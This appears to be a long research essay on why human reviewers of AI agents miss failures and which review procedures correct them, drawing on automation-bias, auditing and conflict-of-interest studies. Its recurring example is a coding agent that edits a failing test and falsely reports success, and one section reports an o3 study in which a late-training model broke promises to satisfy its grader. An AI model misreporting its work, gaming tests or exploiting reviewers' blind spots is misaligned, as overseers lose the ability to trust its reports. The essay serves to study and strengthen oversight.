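The opposite complaint is that human overseers get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

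One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators thought it was closed. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on their instrument readings. A reviewer who relies on an agent's message that it has fixed a bug has the same problem if the tool offers no practical way to check the fix.

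A careless overseer can still take more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

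*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to assign responsibility for AI agents. It argues that if an agent handles dozens of emails an hour, approving every action would defeat the purpose of having it. The user should instead set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the logs and improve the rules. If something goes wrong, the user owes the people affected an explanation even without being at fault, because the user had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

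This argument separates having to explain a harm from deserving blame for it. A manager can owe customers an explanation for an agent's false report without having done anything wrong. The argument also directs attention to whoever could have prevented the harm, often the person who configured the agent rather than the one who clicked "approve". But it works only if that person had a real chance to take precautions. A junior employee who must use an agent someone else configured could still become a crumple zone.

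A company therefore needs to know what its reviewers could have done before it decides how to make them more responsible. Suppose a reviewer had enough time, access to the log and the authority to reject the work, but approved the edited test without looking. Showing the log by default and having the reviewer record what the agent changed would make it harder to look away. Adding a second reviewer could have the opposite effect if each relies on the other. If the reviewer had too little time, or a manager who overruled every rejection, more pressure to take responsibility would only make the job more unfair. In that case the company should change the quota or give the reviewer real authority, and the manager who set those terms should answer for the result.

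Ignorance can protect people from blame, as it did in an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber that Grossman and Hua cite. If a company punishes only reviewers who approved work they knew had a problem, it gives reviewers a reason not to find out about problems. It would do better to hold them responsible for making the checks they had time to make, whatever the results.

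## How much of what overseers miss is ordinary error?

Ordinary error could explain most of what overseers miss, though nobody has measured its share. In one experiment, 86% of the people approving a coding agent's commands let a clearly dangerous one through, and they had little to gain by it. People can miss violations without any moral lapse because they are tired, real violations are rare, they lack the expertise to recognize one, or they trust the machine. The three main studies below tested people who were judging AI output, or what they believed was AI output. None varied the reviewer's stake, so any comparison with motivated blindness is still an inference.

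### What each explanation predicts

Vigilance decline means people notice less the longer they keep watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

People also miss a rare target more often than a common one that is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and decide more readily that nothing is there. If a reviewer checks 400 agent actions a day and one in 1,000 is a violation, a violation will come up about once every two and a half days.

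Automation bias can mislead people even when they are alert, but it isn't universal. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

Reviewers who lack expertise may not realize it. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help most. In the charity experiment, people handed over more of the decisions they found difficult, but reviewers can do that only if they notice the difficulty.

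| Explanation | When reviewers should miss more | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vigilance decline | Late in a long session | A break |
| Low prevalence | When violations are rare | More frequent violations in the queue |
| Automation bias | When a machine gave the wrong verdict | The same verdict under a person's name |
| Lack of expertise | On technically difficult cases | A reviewer who knows the field |
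| Motivated blindness | When a rejection would cost the reviewer something | A reviewer with nothing to lose |

The direction of the mistakes can also help distinguish ordinary error from motivated blindness. A reviewer who trusts a machine too much will reject good work that it wrongly flags and approve bad work that it wrongly clears. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome is likely to err mainly in the direction that suits them.

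*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists skill, motivation, time and resources as separate conditions for effective oversight. The same reviewer can lack several of these, so reviewers may still miss a great deal after their company removes their conflicts of interest.

### Approving a dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But many of those rejections may be requests for changes that have nothing to do with danger.

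Many users no longer get some permission requests. By June 2026, 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command.

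The testers had much less at stake than an engineer who has persuaded a team to adopt an agent. Most of them could expect a rejection to cause a short delay at worst. Many still missed the command, which suggests that ordinary error can produce a very high miss rate without motivated blindness. But they weren't protecting their own files, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People working on their own projects might look more carefully.

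Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Vigilance decline would produce this pattern, and so would habit, in which a person learns that the right answer is always "yes". If less careful testers tended to see more requests, that would also explain part of the drop. The low-prevalence effect probably contributed, since each tester saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often.

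Anthropic published these results to support a decision to make an automatic check the default instead of manual approval, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to look bad.

### Teachers who let a harsh score stand

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ran a cleaner test of automation bias. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, read that a human colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an AI system had.

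The direction of the error also varied at random. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers out of five, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair score. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points off.

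| Original score | Average distance from the fair score, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.384 points | 1.584 points | 0.300 points further off (p = .003) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 points | 1.813 points | 0.108 points closer (p = .685) |

The adjusted figures account for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The effect on harsh scores is 22% of the distance under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.50 points. Without adjustment, the two averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

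The AI label made no detectable difference for lenient scores, though the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. But when Goulas and colleagues analyzed all the teachers together, the label's effect was significantly larger for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

Expertise gave teachers no clear protection, and years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The AI label moved harsh scores further from the fair one among teachers with a postgraduate degree (0.44 points), teachers under 51 (0.46), those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49) and humanities teachers (0.53). The effect was close to zero among teachers without a postgraduate degree, older teachers, those less confident with technology and those who taught science or mathematics. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some confidence intervals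 overlap.

Carelessness can't explain the label's effect, because each teacher saw a randomly assigned label, so careless teachers should have been about equally common in both groups. Motivated blindness is also an unlikely explanation, because the teachers had no stake in the AI system's reputation. The remaining explanation is some form of trust in the machine, though if teachers had simply trusted AI more than a colleague, the label should have protected lenient scores as well.

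One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence (quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*). The evidence is mixed. In the paper's statistical analysis, teachers' beliefs about the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect on harsh scores. But teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague, even when the score was harsh. They gave these ratings after choosing their own score, so they may have been justifying that choice.

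The result is more relevant to a reviewer who checks an automatic monitor's verdicts. That reviewer might be too slow to overrule the monitor when it wrongly flags an agent for cheating. The result applies less directly to the coding agent that edits a failing test and falsely reports success, because the agent is giving its own work a lenient score, and the AI label had no detectable effect on lenient scores.

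### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between paired applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

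Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants who used the generic AI followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Professionals who decided alone favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

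Human oversight therefore failed to correct the AI's discrimination, and the overseers added some of their own. Their stated preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

Blind trust in the AI doesn't explain this well, because even when its overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. The generic AI influenced each decision only slightly, but always in the same direction, and over thousands of decisions that was enough to reverse the average preference between men and women.

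The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A person who ranks two considerations has noticed both, so this is neither ordinary error nor motivated blindness. The interviewees also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which suggests some of their failures came from not knowing what the job required.

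### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same material to reviewers who differ in only one respect. Suppose every reviewer sees 200 pieces of work by a coding agent. In ten, the agent edited a test, left the bug in place and reported success. In ten more, the agent edited a test that was wrong and said so. Another ten contain a technical fault that is just as hard to spot but involves no false report, such as a change that slows the program.

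The researchers would first vary only the reviewers' financial stake. All reviewers would get three minutes per case. Half, chosen at random, would earn a bonus if the agent did well enough for a company to adopt it, and the other half would receive a fixed payment of similar size. The researchers would then vary only the workload, using new reviewers with no stake. Half would get three minutes per case and the other half 72 seconds.

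The honest edits help identify reviewers who reject every edited test without telling good from bad. The technical faults are included because a heavy workload can cause ordinary mistakes as well as ethical fading. If rushed reviewers miss false reports and technical faults equally often, haste is enough to explain the misses, but if they miss many more of the false reports, the deadline may have kept them from considering whether the reports were honest.

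| Result | What it would mean for the edited test |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewers with a stake miss more false reports | Someone who did not recommend the agent should review its work, even if the usual reviewer has plenty of time |
| Rushed reviewers miss more of everything | Reviewers need more time or fewer cases, and replacing them with disinterested people would help little |
| Rushed reviewers miss mainly false reports | The review form should ask whether the agent's report is true |
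| Neither change matters | Reviewers may lack expertise or trust the agent too much, so the next step is to vary their training, or to put a person's name on the same work |

A stake in the outcome and a heavy workload could both matter, and a tired reviewer may be especially likely to settle for the convenient answer. Adding a group of reviewers with both would test whether the two together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

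The experiment would have to be large. If a stake raised the share of false reports that reviewers approve from 21% to 29%, the same gap as among the auditors, researchers would need about 450 independent verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verdicts from the same reviewer are not fully independent, so in practice researchers would need more. A small study that found no effect would be weak evidence that a stake has none.

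### When reviewers' mistakes become training data

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader may be a person or software that applies or imitates people's judgments. A mistaken verdict can therefore affect how the model behaves in many cases besides the one reviewed.

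Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but consistent ones do not. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of five kinds of task, and in each it can report its results honestly or falsely. A perfect reviewer would approve every honest report and reject every false one. Two teams of reviewers each get 20% of their verdicts wrong. The first team's mistakes are random. The second team is always right on four kinds of task and always wrong on the fifth, where a test is failing. On those tasks, it approves false claims of success and rejects honest admissions that the bug remains.

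| Reviewers' mistakes | Honest reports approved | False reports approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, all tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Consistent, four kinds of task | 100% | 0% |
| Consistent, tasks with a failing test | 0% | 100% |

The random team is four times as likely to approve an honest report as a dishonest one in every kind of task. Training will still favor honesty, although more slowly than with perfect reviewers, and more verdicts will make the advantage clearer. With the consistent team, the agent will learn to report honestly except when a test is failing, and more verdicts will strengthen that exception. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would rate the two teams the same.

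Ordinary error can be systematic. A tired reviewer whose easiest option is to click "approve" will mostly make the mistake of approving violations, and will do so most often when they are rare or hard to see. So even if a company finds that its reviewers are tired rather than biased, it can't assume that its training data are safe.

Besides learning when it can get away with a false report, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.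 Each copy then did coding tasks that forced it to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 in the late one. The tendency to side with the grader also rose overall during training in 14 other coding evaluations, which used harmless style questions such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

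The grader in these experiments was an automated process, so applying the results to human reviewers is an inference. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The two models behave differently when the grader is wrong. If human reviewers share a blind spot, a model that seeks their approval would misbehave in the cases they are least likely to notice.

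### The EU's rule on automation bias

The EU AI Act addresses one of these explanations, automation bias, by name. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education and credit scoring. Providers must enable the people overseeing these systems to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside the rule.

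According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. The Act therefore names no motivational bias, such as a tendency to overlook faults in a system that the overseer's employer has paid for. It does require deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but this list does not include independence from the outcome.

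Laux and Ruschemeier see a risk that providers will try to meet their duty to raise awareness of automation bias by simply telling overseers that it exists. They argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. But a provider controls only some of the causes, such as the design of the screen and the instructions. The deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and how much training they get, and the Act does not expressly give deployers a duty to raise awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read such a duty into the deployers' other obligations.

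The duty would also be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves a bias, so a court would need evidence from many decisions. It would also need to know which decisions were right, and people may disagree about that in questions of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check time stamps for signs that overseers weren't paying attention.

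A provider might also protect itself by encouraging overseers to doubt everything. That would have worsened the error of the radiologists, who already gave the AI too little weight. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on all the relevant cognitive biases, not just automation bias. Even then, awareness of bias may do little to counter a conflict of interest, as was the case with the E-Settle advisers.

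The duty does not apply yet. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing the technical standards. The obligations will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

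## Which review procedures correct these failures?

The best-tested way to correct biased review is to stop the party under review from choosing and paying the reviewer, and to recheck a sample of the reviewer's work. A reform of this kind in Gujarat, India, cut false pollution reports by about 80%. Disclosing a conflict of interest is much less reliable and sometimes makes the bias worse. Most other remedies, such as hiding whose system is under review, are supported only by small experiments or plausible arguments. Nearly all the evidence comes from auditors, valuers and laboratory volunteers, so any claim about people who oversee AI is an inference.

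### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

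Before the test, plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four features:

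- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

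Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the readings from both groups of auditors with independent measurements. The table shows the readings for particles in smoke. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
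| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant, so they falsely reported about 29% as compliant. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It did not end false reporting, since auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

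The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so only those plants had much to fear from an honest report. An honest AI evaluator would likewise change little if the release committee ignored the findings.

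Increasing inspections alone was less effective. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, includes preliminary results from a separate arm of the experiment that roughly doubled government inspections. Inspectors cited plants for more violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution.

The researchers tested the four features only as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on one another. A reputation for leniency remains valuable if plants can still choose their auditors, and an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checks them. Some separate evidence supports paying for accuracy, because reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the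 bonuses began. But every auditor under the new system became eligible for the bonuses at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

Gujarat extended the main changes to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose who audits whom, and plants pay a fixed price. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the approved scheme also included expert rechecks. The researchers estimated that the experimental version cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures tentative. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

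### Did the auditors know what they were doing?

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The reform therefore did not merely attract more honest firms. The difference also suggests that the firms knew how to report accurately and chose not to when a plant was paying them.

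The evidence is weaker when the researchers account for real differences in pollution by comparing these firms' reports with the back-checks. The gap between the two systems is then 0.15 standard deviations (p = .12). The comparison also tracks firms rather than individual auditors, and a firm may have sent different teams to plants under the old and new systems.

Motivated blindness could produce the same pattern. People should see the evidence more clearly once they have no stake in the answer, so they would also report differently under the two systems. The low fees are better evidence of deliberate distortion because they suggest that some pollution levels were reported without a measurement. A person can misread an ambiguous case sincerely, but anyone who reports a level without measuring it knows that the number is invented.

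Rewards and penalties can stop people from lying, but they do less to correct biased judgments that people sincerely believe. A $3 prize for accuracy left much of the E-Settle advisers' bias in place, and making the debaters' prize ten times larger did not significantly reduce their bias. An AI reviewer who approves work without opening the log might respond to back-checks and bonuses. A reviewer who reads the log and is convinced by the agent's excuse probably needs a different view of the case, or should not be reviewing that agent. The Gujarat reform may have helped with both problems because it rewarded accuracy and removed the auditor's dependence on the plant.

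### Disclosing the conflict

Organizations often respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some participants advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers with a conflict earned more when the other person guessed high. They inflated their advice when the conflict was secret, and inflated it much more when they had to disclose it. They may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or expected listeners to discount their advice.

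A direct replication of the team's 2011 follow-up, which used house prices, also found that disclosure made advice more biased. The original and replication results together showed that disclosure left the people receiving the advice worse off financially.

The effect seen in students guessing at coins also occurs in experienced professionals. In *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016) tested professional valuers. Disclosing a conflict that favored the valuer's current client increased the bias toward that client. When the valuer had an incentive to act against the client, disclosure made no further difference.

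Disclosure can also reduce bias. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure makes people more aware of the norms they think apply. Advisers who thought their job was to put clients first became less biased, while those who thought self-interest was normal became more biased. In another laboratory experiment, disclosure helped investors when they could also pay to have a biased adviser punished.

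Disclosing that an evaluator owns shares in the developer is therefore useful, but only to whoever assigns the work. A release committee can only guess how much the shares affected the findings, and so how far to discount them. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of this research, argues that organizations should resolve conflicts of interest and not just reveal them. In AI review, that usually means assigning the case to someone else.

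### Rotating reviewers and hiding names

Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings under the old system were false. This rotation rule didn't remove the incentive to please clients, because the next plant could also choose a lenient auditor. Rotation might still interrupt the series of small accommodations that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction, but the Gujarat study didn't test that separately.

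Rotation also loses the knowledge that reviewers have built up. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor who has to learn a client's books might need an assignment longer than a year. The same is probably true of an evaluator who has to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models.

Blinding hides names from reviewers so that they can't tell which answer would be convenient. Some of the evidence for it comes from forensic science. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had matched years earlier in real casework, but told them it was a notorious pair that the FBI had wrongly matched. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Five people are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that irrelevant information can change how experts read the same evidence.

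A company could blind its reviewers by removing the agent's name, version and owner from each case and mixing in work by older versions or competitors' agents. Reviewers may still recognize an agent's style, and blinding also hides useful information, such as the agent's record on similar tasks. Blinding suits individual verdicts better than release decisions, because a committee always knows which model it is about to release. But the committee's evaluators could still score transcripts without knowing which model produced them.

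### Deciding before seeing the answer

Having approvers write down an opinion of the work before they read the agent's summary may not correct their bias. In the auditors' experiment, working out their own figures before seeing the company's did not significantly change the effect of having a side. People who know whom they work for can slant their first estimate too.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is more promising against automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice on a nutrition task. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation, but participants liked them less. Participants were using AI advice, so the experiment doesn't directly test people who judge an AI system's conduct.

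Setting the standard in advance prevents people from adjusting it to fit a favored candidate. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for jobs such as police chief. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever qualifications the man had. When they had to commit to the criteria before learning who the applicants were, the discrimination disappeared. The result deserves caution because it comes from a laboratory study in a period when many such studies were small.

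Medical trials offer more realistic evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the treatments, but researchers who can't choose their main outcome after seeing the results have fewer ways to find a benefit.

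Before anyone runs the tests, a release committee can write down which results would delay a model. The committee may have good reasons to change a threshold later, so the rule should allow exceptions but require a written reason and the approval of someone without a stake in the release. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline also catches repeated small increases in risk that a comparison with the previous version would miss.

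### Answering to someone, and checking in pairs

Expecting to explain a decision also changes how people judge, but Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People are most self-critical when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to shift their judgment toward it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defense.

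A reviewer who has to justify rejections to the product team knows which decision the team wants. It would be better for a rotating panel to ask reviewers for their reasons in a random sample of approvals and rejections. Reviewers should know about the panel before they start, but not who will be on it. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions about accountability rest largely on laboratory studies, and nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with people who review AI.

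Adding a second reviewer can fail as a safeguard because two people can cheat together. In an experiment by Weisel and Shalvi (2015), one participant privately rolled a die and reported the number, then a partner who had seen the report did the same. Both earned money only if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match one time in six, but the participants reported matches about four times in five. Two reviewers on the same team who both want to clear the queue have a similar reason to agree.

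Even when both reviewers are honest, adding the second may help less than it seems. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of false reports. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. If they share a blind spot, or the second trusts the first, both could miss nearly 30%. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first verdict, and preferably belong to a different team. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks weren't eligible to audit those plants themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors for business.

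Ethics training and pledges deserve a small budget. Written promises of honesty seem to help a little, but signing a form before filling it in, rather than after, does not seem to. A reminder to be neutral had no detectable effect on law students in one study. None of these measures removes a reviewer's stake in the outcome or gives the reviewer more time.

### A protocol for the coding agent

These findings suggest a procedure for the invented case of the coding agent that edits a failing test. No one has tested the whole procedure, and only the first and sixth steps resemble parts of the Gujarat package.

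| Step | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Someone outside the product team assigns the case at random to a reviewer who did not recommend the agent and has no bonus tied to it | Motivated blindness | The reviewer may not know the software |
| 2. The review tool hides the agent's name, version and owner | Bias from having a side | Engineering work, and the loss of the agent's track record |
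| 3. A written rule, set in advance, allows an agent to edit a test only if it says so and gives a valid reason | Shifting standards | Awkward cases need an exception process |
| 4. The tool opens the log at the edited test, and the reviewer writes one sentence on what the agent did before seeing the agent's summary | Wilful ignorance and automation bias | About a minute per case |
| 5. The form asks whether the agent's report matches what it did | Ethical fading | A few seconds, plus some disputes about wording |
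| 6. A reviewer from another team repeats a random 20% of cases without seeing the verdicts | Careless or dishonest review | A fifth more review time |
| 7. The company adds seeded cases, which are items with a known right answer, to the queue | Undetected misses of every kind | Time to write, review and remove them |

With this protocol, a reviewer would record that the agent had changed the test before reading the claim that the bug was gone, so the contradiction would be hard to overlook. The reviewer could still decide that the old test was wrong, but would have to give a reason that someone else could check.

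The back-checks would catch repeated carelessness fairly well, but they would usually miss a single mistake. If a reviewer wrongly approves ten edited tests, the chance that at least one is reviewed again is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the second reviewer misses 30% of false reports, the chance that they catch at least one is 78%.

If a proper check takes three minutes and the written sentence adds one, a team with 400 agent actions a day would need 1,600 minutes for the reviews and 320 for the back-checks. That is 32 hours of work, or four full-time reviewers. A company with only one reviewer could apply the full protocol to the riskiest actions. If 60 of the 400 involve changes to tests, the reviews and back-checks for those would take just under five hours. The company should still sample some of the remaining actions, in case its sorting method misses a risky one.

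The form could also bias reviewers. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* reports an experiment in which experienced Big Four auditors used a checklist showing whether a company's disclosure contained all the required elements. The checklist contained no information about whether the company's accounting was appropriate, but using it biased the auditors' judgment of aggressive accounting. A reviewer who has completed every field might similarly feel that the work must be sound. The reviewer should therefore make the final verdict a separate decision from completing the form.

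### How many seeded cases are enough?

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. The company could test the coding agent's reviewers in the same way by taking a past job, editing a test, leaving the bug in place and writing a false summary. Reviewers should know that some cases are planted but not which ones, just as Gujarat's auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not the date.

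Suppose a reviewer misses 15 of 50 seeded cases. The best estimate of the reviewer's miss rate is 30%, but chance could easily have made the result better or worse. The standard error, which measures that uncertainty, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed miss rate and n is the number of cases. Here it is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 0.065. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, which is 13 percentage points. True miss rates from about 17% to 43% therefore fit the result. (Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 19% to 44%.)

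The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. With 60 misses in 200 cases, the interval would run from about 24% to 36%. At five seeded cases a day, a reviewer would complete 50 cases in ten working days and 200 in forty.

A company should be careful about ranking individual reviewers on small samples. If one reviewer misses 15 of 50 cases and a colleague misses 8, the difference between 30% and 16% looks large, but it is only about 1.7 standard errors and could plausibly be luck. The company could pool results to measure the whole team sooner, but it would learn less about each reviewer.

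Seeded cases measure only the kinds of failure someone thought to include. If the company writes obvious ones, the reviewers' scores will be too high. It also needs to include some legitimate test edits among the seeds, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting every edited test. Frequent seeds may also make reviewers more alert, which is good for safety but means the measured miss rate no longer applies to a queue without seeds.

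### Proposals for outside assessment

Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American proposals for outside review from states, Congress, the executive branch and industry.

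The Massachusetts Senate has approved a provision that would require outside evaluators to check the strongest AI models for catastrophic risks. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version has no such provision, and that the bill will lapse unless the two chambers agree by January 5, 2027. California's existing law, SB 53, relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and gives government bodies power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) supports this approach but says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

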